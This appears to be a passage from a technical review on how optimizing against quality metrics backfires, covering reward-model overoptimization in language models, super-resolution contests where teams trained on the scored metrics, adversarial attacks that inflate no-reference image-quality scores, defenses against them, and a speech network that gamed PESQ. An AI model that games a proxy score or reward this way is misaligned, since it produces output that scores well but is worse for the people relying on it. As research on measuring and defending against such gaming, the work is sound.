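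Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores. A larger language model gained less from optimization but didn't overoptimize more. Penalizing drift had much the same effect as stopping early. Reinforcement learning drifted much further than best-of-n selection to reach a similar gold score, so KL divergence, which measures that drift, can't be used to compare how strongly the two methods optimize.

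If the errors are normally distributed, regressional Goodhart can't make expected quality fall, because expected quality always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, so their curves don't show any mistakes it shared with the smaller reward models.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

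Gui and colleagues found few failures in small searches. With 32 answers per question, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in only 6 of their 65 combinations, all of them programming tasks. In one of the six, quality clearly rose and then fell, peaking with a search of two answers. In three others, selection lowered quality from the start. A rise and fall is therefore not inevitable in a small search, but even a small search can lower quality when the metric gives its top scores to poor answers.

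These experiments used language models, and the values of α and β don't carry over to images. But the same pattern occurs in image generators. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as rising scores on images that people judge to be worse.

### How much pressure each premise can bear

| Use of the metric | Premise most likely to fail |
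|---|---|
| Scoring an unfamiliar kind of image, with no optimization | Agreement with viewers |
| Choosing among a few finished images | None, if the correlation is high on that generator's images |
| Choosing among thousands or millions | Small errors at the highest scores |
| Revising a program over months to win a contest | Resemblance to the test set |
| Training against the score or following its gradient | Resemblance, then small errors at the highest scores |

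If a metric predicts ratings well on a program's images, that justifies using it for light selection, such as choosing a denoising setting or keeping the best of ten outputs. As the search grows, the result depends more on the metric's rarest errors and less on its average accuracy. How large a search is safe depends on how common those errors are, and a test set of ordinary size is too small to measure that.

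The number of images tried is a poor measure of optimization pressure for training and gradient methods. Random selection finds an overrated image only if the generator happens to produce one, whereas a program that follows the gradient changes its output specifically to raise the score. If the gradient leads to an image overrated by 10 points, the program could reach it within a few hundred steps, even if the original generator would almost never have produced it.

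## Super-resolution ranked and trained by no-reference metrics

Super-resolution offers a practical test of these arguments. Researchers have ranked super-resolution programs with no-reference metrics since 2018, and some have since trained networks to score well on them.

### Why accuracy and realism conflict

*The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) explained why a score computed without the original image seemed necessary. It distinguished distortion, how much a restored image differs from the original, from perceptual quality, how much it looks like a real photograph. Full-reference metrics such as PSNR and SSIM measure distortion.

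To define perceptual quality, they imagine an ideal judge who sees an image and must say whether it is a real photograph or a program's output. The judge's chance of being right is

1/2 + d/2

where d is the total variation distance between the program's outputs and real photographs. It is 0 if the program produces every kind of image exactly as often as it occurs among real photographs, which leaves the judge guessing, and 1 if the two sets have nothing in common.

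Suppose a small image leaves it equally likely that a certain pixel in the original was black (0) or white (1). A program that minimizes the average squared error will choose gray (0.5), and its squared error will always be 0.25. If the originals contain no gray, the judge will immediately recognize that the output isn't an original. A program that picks black or white at random produces realistic output but is wrong half the time, so its average squared error is 0.5.

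Blau and Michaeli prove that this trade-off exists for every full-reference metric, so a better metric can't remove it. The trade-off is steepest at the extremes, so a program that is already close to the lowest possible distortion must give up a lot of perceptual quality to reduce distortion slightly further. For squared error, they also prove that perfect perceptual quality requires at most twice the lowest possible error, a loss of about 3 decibels of PSNR. The random choice in the example has exactly twice the lowest possible error.

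They therefore recommended judging restoration programs by one full-reference and one no-reference metric together. When they compared 16 super-resolution programs this way, using NIQE for perceptual quality, none combined very low distortion with a very good NIQE score. For tasks where no-reference metrics are inaccurate, such as removing heavy blur, they recommended human ratings or a network trained to tell a program's outputs from real photographs.

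The proof gives a reason to measure realism, but it doesn't justify using NIQE to do so. The distance d compares all of a program's output with the full variety of real photographs, whereas NIQE scores one image at a time. A program that put the same convincing bricks on every wall could have an excellent average NIQE score but a large d, because real walls vary.

### The 2018 PIRM contest

Blau, Mechrez and colleagues (2018), in *2018 PIRM Challenge on Perceptual Image Super-resolution*, describe a contest built on this proposal. Entrants enlarged 100 test photographs fourfold, and the organizers measured realism with a perceptual index:

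index = ((10 − Ma score) + NIQE) / 2

The Ma score is a super-resolution metric from Ma and colleagues, and higher scores are better. A program with a Ma score of 9 and a NIQE of 3 gets an index of 2. Lower index values are better.

If the index alone had decided the ranking, an entrant could have done well with realistic pictures of the wrong scene. The organizers therefore set limits on the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the typical difference in brightness from the original on a scale of 0 to 255. The limits defined three regions, and the entry with the lowest index in each region won.

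| Region | RMSE limit | Winner's RMSE | Winner's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5 | 11.48 | 2.71 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 12.40 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 16 | 15.30 | 1.98 |

The winners' results fit the predicted shape of the trade-off. From region 1 to region 2, error rose by 0.9 levels and the index improved by 0.51. From region 2 to region 3, error rose by another 2.9 levels, but the index improved by only 0.22.

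Twenty-one teams took part. To check the index, the organizers asked 35 people to rate the outputs of the top ten entries and two older programs from 1 (definitely fake) to 4 (definitely real). Unlike the viewers in PIPAL, the raters never saw the originals, so they judged how real the outputs looked rather than how closely they matched the originals.

Over the ten entries, the index had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the average ratings. With so few entries, the 95% confidence interval is wide, about 0.4 to 0.96 by a standard approximation. The index mostly captured the large differences between regions. Within a region, where the winners were decided, its ranking often differed from the raters', which led the organizers to call for better metrics.

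Blau and colleagues also looked separately at the entries with average ratings above 2.3. NIQE and the index still tracked the ratings there, but BRISQUE, the Ma score and LPIPS did not. Since the Ma score makes up half of the index, the index probably tracked the ratings because of NIQE. This result comes from fewer than ten programs, and in PIPAL, NIQE ranked the four GAN-based programs almost in reverse order.

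Raters' preferences also varied between photographs, which the averages don't show. On a picture of a building, raters liked the output of EDSR, an older program trained for accuracy, and disliked the region 3 entries, which tend to distort large structures. The region 3 entries did better on a picture of carved stone because they added convincing fine texture.

### Whether PIRM's entrants optimized the index

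The organizers' review of the entrants' training losses doesn't mention the index, NIQE or the Ma score. Most teams combined an adversarial loss, the kind used to train GANs, with a feature loss, which compares a neural network's features for the output and the original. The Ma score would have been hard to train on because it comes from decision trees, whose outputs change in jumps and so provide no useful gradient.

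Teams could still optimize the index by trial and error. They had 100 validation photographs throughout the contest and could each submit up to ten final entries. They clearly tuned their programs to the error limits, as the top four entries in region 1 had errors between 11.44 and 11.50, just within the limit of 11.5. But trial and error optimizes the index much less strongly than training on it does, and the correlation of 0.83 may not hold for programs trained to lower the index.

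### Scoring at NTIRE

Unlike PIRM, the perceptual track that NTIRE introduced in 2025 has no error limit. It ranks teams by the six-metric formula given earlier, without input from viewers.

According to *NTIRE 2025 Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (×4)*, the first winner, a team called SNUCV, trained its program partly with CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. The team's extra loss was

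1 − (similarity to "Good photo") + (similarity to "Bad photo")

This is close to one of the scored metrics, CLIP-IQA, which also uses CLIP to judge quality. SNUCV's average CLIP-IQA score was 0.75, compared with 0.63 for the second-place team.

By 2026, the leading teams were training on the scored metrics. Chen and colleagues report that the winner, SamsungAICamera, used all six metrics as losses. The usual code for NIQE was unstable in training, so the team replaced it with a differentiable approximation. The runner-up trained on every scored metric except NIQE.

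SamsungAICamera had also entered in 2025, with a similar pair of networks but no losses based on the scored metrics. Its perceptual score rose from 3.77 that year to 4.79 the next.

| Metric | 2025 entry | 2026 entry | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-IQA | 0.493 | 0.966 | 0.47 |
| MANIQA | 0.357 | 0.632 | 0.28 |
| MUSIQ | 62.1 | 76.3 | 0.14 |
| NIQE (lower is better) | 4.41 | 3.62 | 0.08 |
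| DISTS (lower is better) | 0.093 | 0.065 | 0.03 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.168 | 0.149 | 0.02 |

The three learned no-reference metrics account for almost nine-tenths of the gain. The new losses may not explain the whole gain, because the team also changed how its two networks share information. Viewers may well prefer the newer output, since the team trained the earlier 2025 version for accuracy, but the contest results don't show how much of the one-point gain they would notice.

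The third-placed team, HONORAICamera, added a CLIP loss to raise its CLIP-IQA score in the contest, but reported that the loss can introduce false textures and other fine artifacts. It said that for practical use, leaving the loss out gives more natural textures and better visual quality. Another team, IK-LAB, came 23rd of 31 in the perceptual track and attributed this partly to its decision not to train on the metrics.

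A related contest adds speed on a phone chip to the same six-metric score. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The First Challenge on Mobile Real-World Image Super-Resolution at NTIRE 2026*, give the formula:

final score = 2^(perceptual score) × speedup^0.2

One extra point of perceptual score doubles the final score, and a program would have to run 32 times faster to gain as much from speed. The top three teams all trained on metrics that counted toward the score. The fifth-placed team, YuFans, raised CLIP-IQA and MUSIQ without any training. It blended the outputs of two existing programs, then sharpened the result, increased local contrast and raised the color saturation by 20%. Sharpening and contrast enhancement had also inflated VMAF, a hand-built metric, so learned metrics don't necessarily prevent this kind of inflation.

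The organizers don't treat any of this as cheating. The mobile contest's rules call it "a fair practice" to use no-reference metrics in both training and testing. Chen and colleagues credit SamsungAICamera with balancing objective metrics and subjective quality, although viewers' ratings did not count toward its rank.

Some other NTIRE contests use human judges. The formula in *NTIRE 2025 the 2nd Restore Any Image Model (RAIM) in the Wild* (2025) includes NIQE, but ten experienced practitioners judged the results for photographs without an original. They looked for natural texture and faithfulness to the input, and wanted programs to leave some brightness noise so flat areas would not look too smooth.

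In a 2026 contest on flash portraits, expert judges' blind choices counted for 30% of the final score and objective metrics for 70%. *NTIRE 2026 The 3rd Restore Any Image Model (RAIM) Challenge* (2026) reports that several programs that had led on the metrics moved considerably in the ranking once the experts' choices were included. The organizers attribute this to a gap between metrics and human perception. But adding any new component can reorder close competitors, and the earlier phase mainly measured accuracy, so the result is weak evidence about no-reference metrics in particular.

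*The Second Challenge on Real-World Face Restoration at NTIRE 2026* (2026) describes a contest that ranks face restoration programs by a weighted quality score and uses a face recognition network to check identity. The identity check guards against programs that raise their score by producing an attractive face that belongs to someone else.

### How well metrics agree with people on super-resolved images

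Zhang, Rangrej and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Perceptual Super-Resolution via Image Quality Predictors*, asked whether no-reference metrics could replace human raters in training. They first tested 20 metrics, in 42 versions, on SBS180K, a collection of about 176,000 image pairs. Each pair shows the same small image enlarged by two programs, and the dataset records the share of people who preferred each result.

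For its first comparison, *Augmenting Perceptual Super-Resolution via Image Quality Predictors* used three image pairs for each of the 404 combinations of programs, 1,212 in total. The table, with figures from the paper's supplement, shows how often some of the metrics gave the better rating to the image most people preferred.

| Metric | Type | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| PaQ-2-PiQ | Learned | 76.4% |
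| MUSIQ | Learned | 74.5% |
| Q-Align | Learned | 73.8% |
| MANIQA | Learned | 70.5% |
| CLIP-IQA | Learned | 68.4% |
| Ma score | Hand-built | 65.1% |
| PIRM index | Hand-built | 62.4% |
| BRISQUE | Hand-built | 55.1% (61.0% in another version) |
| NIQE | Hand-built | 51.9% (56.4% in another version) |

Guessing would be right about half the time. With 1,212 pairs, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the lower figure for NIQE is hardly distinguishable from guessing. Results from different software versions of NIQE and BRISQUE differ by 4 to 6 points, which is a reason to report which version a study used.

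NIQE had done much better at PIRM. One reason may be that the PIRM correlation compares averages over many photographs, which cancel some of a metric's errors, while SBS180K tests a metric on one pair at a time. That can't be the whole explanation, because NIQE and the index also did best when Blau and colleagues compared outputs image by image. The PIRM study had only 12 programs, including EDSR, whose blurry results most raters called definitely fake. SBS180K covers many more combinations of programs, and NIQE may be less able to tell their outputs apart.

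Zhang and colleagues then compared the seven best metrics on the full collection, leaving out pairs on which people split evenly. MUSIQ agreed with people on 80.0% of the training pairs and 82.7% of the test pairs. The researchers chose it for their training experiments.

### Letting a metric choose the training targets

A super-resolution network normally learns to turn a small image into a particular large one, its target. For each small image, the HGGT dataset offers the original large image and four enhanced versions of it as possible targets. People have labeled each enhanced version as better than the original, similar or worse. The standard method picks a target at random from the versions labeled better.

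Zhang and colleagues ignored the labels. For each training example, they cut the same patch from all five versions and used the one with the highest MUSIQ score. This optimizes for MUSIQ only mildly, because the score is used only to select among existing images.

In 1,270 of the dataset's 20,193 sets, people judged at least one enhanced version worse than the original. In 95% of those sets, MUSIQ ranked a worse version above one they had judged similar to the original. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the worse versions may not look poor on their own, or may have artifacts that a metric can't detect without the original. They expected little harm in training because bad versions are rare. About 6% of the training sets contain one, and MUSIQ ranks it first in about a third of those, so the network would learn from a bad target about 2% of the time. That share could be much higher if a developer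 made the enhanced versions with a less reliable program.

### Training directly for a higher score

The other approach was to add the metric to the loss:

loss = (usual training loss) − 0.05 × (MUSIQ score of the output)

When Zhang and colleagues trained the network this way without further restrictions, it produced artifacts, including stripes in smooth skies and alternating red and blue pixels along some edges. They compare this to an adversarial attack, in which small changes to an image greatly alter a neural network's output.

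They reduced the problem with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the network's existing weights and trains only a small correction to some of its layers. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, so for a layer with 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a correction of rank 48 has 96,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million. This limits how far training can change the network, and it removed much of the patterned noise. MUSIQ's errors remain, so artifacts that a small correction can produce may still raise the score.

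The table shows results on 100 test images for SwinIR, one of the two trained networks. NIMA and Q-Align are learned no-reference metrics that were not used in training. The last row shows results for the highest-scoring of the five versions of each image.

| Training method | PSNR | LPIPS (lower is better) | MUSIQ | NIMA | Q-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets that people labeled better | 22.30 | 0.169 | 66.4 | 5.16 | 3.56 |
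| Targets chosen by MUSIQ | 22.08 | 0.167 | 68.1 | 5.21 | 3.67 |
| Targets chosen by MUSIQ, then direct training with LoRA | 21.77 | 0.174 | 70.8 | 5.29 | 3.75 |
| Highest-scoring available version | – | – | 69.6 | 5.28 | 3.78 |

Each step raised all three no-reference scores and lowered PSNR, as expected from the trade-off between perceptual quality and distortion. The gains on NIMA and Q-Align suggest that the network did more than exploit errors specific to MUSIQ. But these two metrics are only partly independent of MUSIQ. On the SBS180K pairs that MUSIQ got wrong, each was also wrong 56% to 60% of the time.

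After direct training, the network's MUSIQ score was higher than that of the best available versions, even though the network started from much smaller images. The gap was wider for the other network, Real-ESRGAN. When Zhang and colleagues gave it human-selected targets and then trained it directly, it scored 72.7 on MUSIQ, against 69.6 for the best versions. It also scored higher than they did on NIMA (5.37 against 5.28), but lower on Q-Align (3.69 against 3.78). Since the outputs did not beat the best versions on all three metrics, some of the MUSIQ gain may not reflect better images.

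The strongest evidence for the method is a study in which twelve volunteers each compared 25 pairs of images, using a slider to switch between outputs from the final SwinIR model and the model trained on human-selected targets. On average, they preferred the final model 69.7% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 79%. Since that model used both MUSIQ-selected targets and direct training, the study can't show how much each contributed. It also tested only one strength of optimization, so we don't know how much further the score could rise before viewers stopped preferring the results.

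Some individual failures were severe. In one patch containing text, the directly trained Real-ESRGAN model mangled the letters but scored 75.2 on MUSIQ, compared with 48.9 for the original. Zhang and colleagues note that people might prefer blurred letters to wrong ones.

They also tried strengthening the adversarial loss instead of using a quality metric, which left the no-reference scores almost unchanged or slightly worse. They suspect that a GAN's discriminator learns to detect the patterns its generator currently produces rather than to judge quality in general. This limits Blau and Michaeli's suggestion to use a discriminator where no-reference metrics fail, at least if a developer also wants to optimize against it.

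Finally, Zhang and colleagues replaced MUSIQ with PaQ-2-PiQ, which had agreed with people most often on the 1,212 pairs. With human-selected targets, direct training on PaQ-2-PiQ raised SwinIR's Q-Align score from 3.56 to only 3.58, compared with 3.70 for MUSIQ. MUSIQ was therefore the better metric to optimize in this test, even though PaQ-2-PiQ better predicted people's choices. The comparison isn't conclusive, because they did not search thoroughly for the settings that suit PaQ-2-PiQ, and the same loss weight can influence training more with one metric than with another.

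## Raising a score by following its gradient

A network trained on a metric, as SwinIR was on MUSIQ, follows the metric's gradient. The gradient lists, for every pixel value in the image, how fast the score rises as that value increases. A program can use it to find the tiny changes that raise the score fastest, whether or not viewers would notice or like them.

### Why tiny changes add up

The sum of squared second differences, used earlier to measure sharpness, gives a small example. For the edge with brightness 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 1, the sum is 0.5 and its gradient is

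0, 1, −2, 0, 2, −1, 0

A program following the largest gradient entries darkens the third pixel and brightens the fifth, which is how halos begin. If it may change each pixel by at most 0.05, it gains most by raising every pixel with a positive entry by 0.05 and lowering every pixel with a negative entry by the same amount. The predicted gain is 0.05 × (1 + 2 + 2 + 1), or 0.3.

The same reasoning works for any metric with a gradient. If g₁, g₂ and so on are the gradient entries and d₁, d₂ and so on are small changes to the pixel values, then

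change in score ≈ g₁ × d₁ + g₂ × d₂ + …

If no change is larger than e, no term can be larger than e times the absolute value of its gradient entry. Giving every change the size e and the sign of its entry brings all the terms to that maximum at once, so

largest change in score ≈ e × (|g₁| + |g₂| + …)

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) derive this result in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No-Reference Image Quality Models* and build a defense on it. The result is an approximation, not a strict limit, because the gradient changes as the image does. In the example, the true gain is 0.39.

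Many tiny changes to an image can add up to a large change in its score. Suppose a metric runs from 0 to 100 and every gradient entry for a 512 by 512 color image is 0.00002 points per brightness level, up or down. Changing one value by 2 levels out of 255 moves the score by 0.00004 points. Changing all 786,432 values by 2 levels, each in the direction that raises the score, adds about 31 points. Random grain of the same strength would typically move the score by only about 0.04 points, because the increases and decreases nearly cancel. LIVE contains random noise but no coordinated patterns, so a metric can do well on LIVE and still be easy to manipulate.

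### Changes that viewers can't see

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop*, looked for changes that move a metric's score a long way without being visible. Starting from an image x₀ with a known MOS, their program searches for the image x that maximizes

−D(x, x₀) + λ × (score of x − MOS of x₀)²

D is a full-reference metric that penalizes visible differences, and λ sets how much the error in the score counts. Because the error is squared, the program can push the score up or down. In practice, it was easier to raise the scores of poor images and lower those of good ones.

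They used four versions of D: SSIM, LPIPS, DISTS and the largest change to any pixel. None of these reliably predicts what people can see, so human viewers judged whether the changes were visible. For each of 12 images from LIVE, the program took 200 small steps along the gradient at each of 32 values of λ. Fifteen viewers then saw each altered image and its starting image for one second apiece and said whether they looked different. A change counted as invisible if viewers missed it 75% of the time. The researchers kept the invisible change that moved the score most.

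The table shows the results for the four metrics. The rank correlations after the attack cover the 12 starting images and their 12 altered versions. The stability score compares how far the metric could have moved on its scale with how far it did move. A score of zero means the metric moved as far as it could, and higher scores are better. The ranges cover the four versions of D.

| Metric | Type | Rank correlation before | Rank correlation after | Stability |
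|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRISQUE | Hand-built | 0.92 | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.38 to 0.74 |
| CORNIA | Learned dictionary of image patches | 0.97 | 0.01 to 0.21 | 0.22 to 0.91 |
| Ma19 | Four-layer network | 0.91 | 0.10 to 0.24 | 0.38 to 0.62 |
| UNIQUE | Larger network, trained on six rated databases | 0.93 | −0.18 to −0.10 | 0.09 to 0.21 |

Nearly all the pixel changes were smaller than 4 levels out of 255. For BRISQUE, they were mainly in smooth and textured areas, where its normalized values are easiest to alter. A program searched for these worst cases, so the low correlations don't estimate how often the metrics fail on ordinary photographs.

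Image alterations that distorted one metric's scores usually didn't distort the others', whose rank correlations stayed between 0.61 and 0.98. A second metric can therefore often show that a score has risen without a real gain in image quality, provided nobody has optimized against it too.

### Oversensitivity and blindness

Zhang and colleagues also maximized each metric's score with no penalty for visible differences. All four metrics gave higher scores to images with annoying distortions.

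In the first experiment, the metric's score changed a great deal when viewers saw no change, and in the second, it didn't reflect damage that viewers saw clearly. The second fault is easy to find near any image. With BRISQUE, as with any metric that has a gradient, all but a few of the independent ways to alter an image slightly leave the score almost the same. A program can make many such changes in a row, and the score won't show whether the picture is getting worse.

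A metric that only overreacts to changes people can't see mostly wastes a developer's effort, because the score rises while the picture looks the same. A metric that misses visible flaws lets the picture get worse. The two problems combine as optimization continues, because a pattern that raises the score while invisible often keeps raising it after it becomes visible.

A metric can also resist manipulation without measuring quality. A program that gives every image a score of 50 has a gradient of zero and can't be manipulated, but it detects no differences between images. A metric therefore has to be tested both for how much its score moves under attack and for how well it agrees with viewers.

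### Which learned metrics held up

Antsiferova and colleagues compared 15 learned no-reference metrics under nine attacks designed to raise their scores. Four follow the gradient in one step or ten. Three add a single pattern, prepared in advance, to every image. The last two are meant to make the damage less visible, for example by concentrating it in textured areas.

They rescaled each metric so that its scores on unaltered images ran from 0 to 1, then converted all the metrics to a common scale, because halving a metric's scores would also halve its gradient without changing how it ranks images. The main measures were the average gain in score and the stability score. The stability score here is a base-10 logarithm, so a value of 1 means the metric's score typically moved a tenth as far as it could have. The table shows eight of the metrics, and its last column shows how far the distribution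 of scores shifted under a ten-step gradient attack.

| Metric | Average gain, all attacks | Stability | Shift under ten-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 0.10 | 0.99 | 1.40 |
| NIMA | 0.17 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| RANK-IQA | 0.18 | 0.84 | 1.06 |
| META-IQA | 0.24 | 1.17 | 1.31 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| MDTVSFA | 0.28 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| PaQ-2-PiQ | 0.52 | 0.45 | 1.19 |
| FPR | 2.59 | −0.23 | 3.34 |

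FPR was by far the easiest metric to manipulate, and its score rose on average by more than twice its normal range. Antsiferova and colleagues name MANIQA, META-IQA, NIMA, RANK-IQA and MDTVSFA as the safer choices.

The last column is more relevant to optimization than the averages, because training also follows the gradient for many steps. MANIQA has the lowest average gain partly because the prepared patterns lowered its score. MANIQA came 12th of 15 under the ten-step attack, while CLIP-IQA came first.

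Most of the robust metrics crop or shrink the image before scoring it. NIMA and RANK-IQA, for example, shrink it to 224 by 224 pixels. This probably removes some of the altered detail, but it can remove real flaws as well. The study used SSIM, PSNR and mean squared error, not human viewers, to estimate how much damage the attacks did.

### Robust metrics and awkward gradients

The comparison included no hand-built no-reference metrics, so it can't show whether these are more robust than learned ones. Antsiferova and colleagues point out that PSNR is hard to manipulate because any change to a pixel lowers it, but this protection depends on having the original image, which no-reference metrics don't use.

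The best evidence for hand-built metrics is that BRISQUE was more stable than UNIQUE under all four versions of D. But it was not consistently more stable than CORNIA or Ma19, and its ranking of the images also collapsed. The experiment also doesn't show whether BRISQUE's score is inherently harder to change or whether 200 steps along its gradient made less progress.

A gradient attack can fail for reasons that have little to do with the metric's robustness. Liu and colleagues found that Zhang and colleagues' attack typically changed MANIQA's score by 0.08 points out of 100, while a simpler one-step attack changed it by 15.5.

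Metrics with awkward gradients, such as NIQE and the Ma score, can still be used for training. *Image Super-Resolution using Explicit Perceptual Loss* (2020) used both as training losses, and SamsungAICamera later used an approximation of NIQE.

An optimizer can also work without a gradient. The attack in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks Against Image Quality Assessment Models* (Ran, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses only the scores that a metric returns. It changes randomly placed squares of an image by 3 brightness levels and keeps a change if it moves the score in the desired direction. It misled all four of the neural-network metrics tested, so hiding a metric's gradient isn't enough to protect it. The tests don't show how much effort it would take to mislead a hand-built metric.

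### Making a metric harder to manipulate

If the largest change in score is about e times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, then a metric with a smaller sum should be harder to manipulate. Liu and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the training of four learned metrics:

loss = (error in predicting ratings) + λ × (sum of absolute gradient entries)²

Calculating the sum exactly during training is slow, so they estimated it by raising each pixel's value by a small amount h where its gradient entry is positive, lowering it by h where the entry is negative, and dividing the resulting change in score by h.

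The table shows the results on LIVE in the Wild. The last two columns give the typical change in score under a one-step attack, on a scale where human ratings run from 0 to 100.

| Metric | Rank correlation, standard training | Rank correlation, with penalty | Change under attack, standard training | Change under attack, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperIQA | 0.899 | 0.859 | 19.2 | 7.9 |
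| DBCNN | 0.866 | 0.856 | 32.8 | 19.1 |
| LinearityIQA | 0.832 | 0.820 | 48.1 | 37.0 |
| MANIQA | 0.876 | 0.871 | 15.5 | 6.6 |

Three of the metrics lost little accuracy, but the remaining changes were still large. A heavier penalty reduced these changes further but made the metrics less accurate.

Adversarial training attacks the current version of the metric at each step and adds the altered images to the training data. Each altered image needs a rating, and collecting new ratings from viewers would cost too much. Keeping the original rating trains the metric to ignore noise that viewers might see. *Increasing the Robustness of Image Quality Assessment Models Through Adversarial Training* (Chistyakova, Antsiferova and colleagues, 2024) instead lowers the rating in proportion to the loss of SSIM. If the original image is rated 4 and the altered version has an SSIM of 0.95, the altered version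 gets a rating of 3.8.

With this correction, the rank correlation with viewers' judgments fell by no more than 1.8% for any of four metrics. In a separate test of LinearityIQA, the method helped against almost all of 16 attacks, except one that changes colors, because the training images contained only noise.

A later test in *Robustness as Architecture* (Meleshin, Chistyakova and colleagues, 2025) found much larger drawbacks. It compared both methods with the paper's own, which inserts a layer that can't amplify small changes, removes the least important 10% of the network's weights and then briefly retrains the network. The table gives the rank correlation on KonIQ-10k, followed by the rise in score under an eight-step attack, totaled over several attack strengths.

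| Defense | KonCept | LinearityIQA | TReS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.915 / 1.19 | 0.926 / 1.82 | 0.918 / 1.09 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.794 / 0.25 | 0.904 / 1.48 | 0.887 / 0.75 |
| Adversarial training | 0.815 / 0.08 | 0.855 / 1.37 | 0.886 / 1.09 |
| New layer | 0.884 / 0.53 | 0.921 / 1.48 | 0.919 / 1.08 |

Adversarial training nearly eliminated the rise for KonCept but reduced its rank correlation by 0.1. In the 2024 study, the same metric's correlation fell by only about 0.01. Chistyakova worked on both studies, so the gap probably reflects differences in training settings. A developer therefore can't assume the drop will be as small as in the 2024 study. For TReS, neither adversarial training nor the new layer made a noticeable difference.

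Other defenses alter the image before scoring it, for example by shrinking it. These help mainly when the attacker doesn't know about them. Chistyakova and colleagues found that shrinking images to 80% raised KonCept's stability score from 0.71 to 0.99 under a one-step attack, but the score fell to 0.65 when the attacker accounted for the shrinking. *Guardians of Image Quality* (2024) compares 30 defenses on nine no-reference metrics, using both attacks that ignore the defense and attacks that account for it. Only the results for the latter apply to a developer who trains on the defended metric, because the training gradient also passes through the shrinking step.

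Certified defenses, such as *FS-IQA* (2025), aim to guarantee a limit on how far the score can move when the image changes by a given small amount, but a generator can change an image by far more than that. A developer can also cancel the effect of a smaller gradient by giving the metric more weight in the training loss.

### Whether a trained generator behaves like an attacker

An attacker adjusts the pixels of one image at a time to mislead the metric. A developer training a generator wants better pictures, and the generator must use the same weights for every image and usually has a fidelity term in its loss. The generator might therefore not find the strange patterns that attacks find.

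The mathematics gives limited support for this. Training uses the same pixel gradient as an attack, although the network's structure limits which changes it can make. But in the comparison by Antsiferova and colleagues, adding prepared patterns to images raised many metrics' scores, even on images the patterns had not been fitted to, and a network can easily learn to add one pattern to everything it produces.

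Kashkarov, Chistov and colleagues (2024), in *Can No-Reference Quality-Assessment Methods Serve as Perceptual Losses for Super-Resolution?*, tested this by training three video super-resolution networks on a fidelity term combined with each of seven learned no-reference metrics in turn. Only PaQ-2-PiQ and CLIP-IQA produced no artificial patterns, and PaQ-2-PiQ had a far smaller weight than the others. Training on HyperIQA raised the HyperIQA score by 83% but blurred the picture. Training on MANIQA, whose score rose least on average under attack, produced green dotted edges. PSNR and SSIM scores barely changed despite the damage.

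Kashkarov and colleagues compared the patterns to those from adversarial attacks. Adding LPIPS to the loss reduced the patterns for every metric except NIMA. The researchers concluded that the artifacts canceled out the gains, but they relied on their own judgment of the images and not a panel of viewers.

Speech researchers have tested this approach with a hand-built metric and human listeners. PESQ, an official standard from 2001 that has since been withdrawn, predicts how listeners would rate a telephone recording by comparing it with the clean original. In *The PESQetarian* (2024), de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues trained a network with about 30 million weights to remove background noise while maximizing a differentiable version of PESQ. They trained a second version of the same network to minimize the squared error instead. The table shows average results on recordings that neither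 version had trained on. POLQA is the standard that replaced PESQ.

| Recording | PESQ | POLQA | Words a speech recognizer got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy input | 1.97 | 3.11 | 8.3% |
| Network trained on squared error | 2.78 | 3.87 | 7.6% |
| Network trained on PESQ (the "PESQetarian") | 3.82 | 1.46 | 8.5% |

The PESQetarian's PESQ of 3.82 would have counted as state of the art, but the network added high-pitched artifacts to the speech. When ten audio experts rated ten recordings from 0 to 100, they scored its output lowest, below the noisy input. They scored the network trained on squared error highest, although its PESQ was more than a point lower than the PESQetarian's.

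This is strong evidence against the objection. Nobody had designed the network to attack PESQ, but it found a weakness that carried over to new recordings. De Oliveira and colleagues also adjusted six recordings directly, sample by sample, for 25,000 steps, which raised the recordings' average PESQ to 3.76, about the same as the network achieved on the full test set. PESQ, like VMAF, could be exploited even though it compares the output with the original.

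The experiment partly exaggerates the danger, because the PESQetarian had no fidelity term. De Oliveira and colleagues also warn that which weaknesses a network exploits depends on the loss weights and its random starting point. Restricting training can help in image restoration, where viewers preferred the SwinIR model whose training on MUSIQ was limited to a small correction to its weights.

Optimization can also help designers find a metric's weaknesses. De Oliveira and colleagues trained another version of the network to raise PESQ while distorting the speech as much as possible. It learned to put a loud click at the start of each recording. They then added a click without using a network, by replacing the first sample of each noisy recording with the value 666. Average PESQ rose from 1.97 to 3.46, a score that would have ranked fourth on a public leaderboard in June 2024.

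The trick works because PESQ adjusts for loudness using the sum of the squared samples, and one enormous sample dominates that sum. PESQ then severely underestimates the noise in the rest of the recording. PESQ also doesn't detect the click, because a later step multiplies the first sample by zero. When loudness was based on the 85th percentile of the squared samples instead, the click had almost no effect on the differentiable version's scores, which still had a linear correlation of 0.973 with the real PESQ. The PESQetarian's high-pitched artifacts exploit a different weakness, which this change doesn't fix.

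## Learned quality predictors as rewards for image generators

The weaknesses of PESQ and the Laplacian score come from specific parts of their formulas. A learned metric learns its features from data, often people's choices between pairs of images, so it might have fewer such weaknesses. Developers have tested this by using learned metrics as rewards for text-to-image models.

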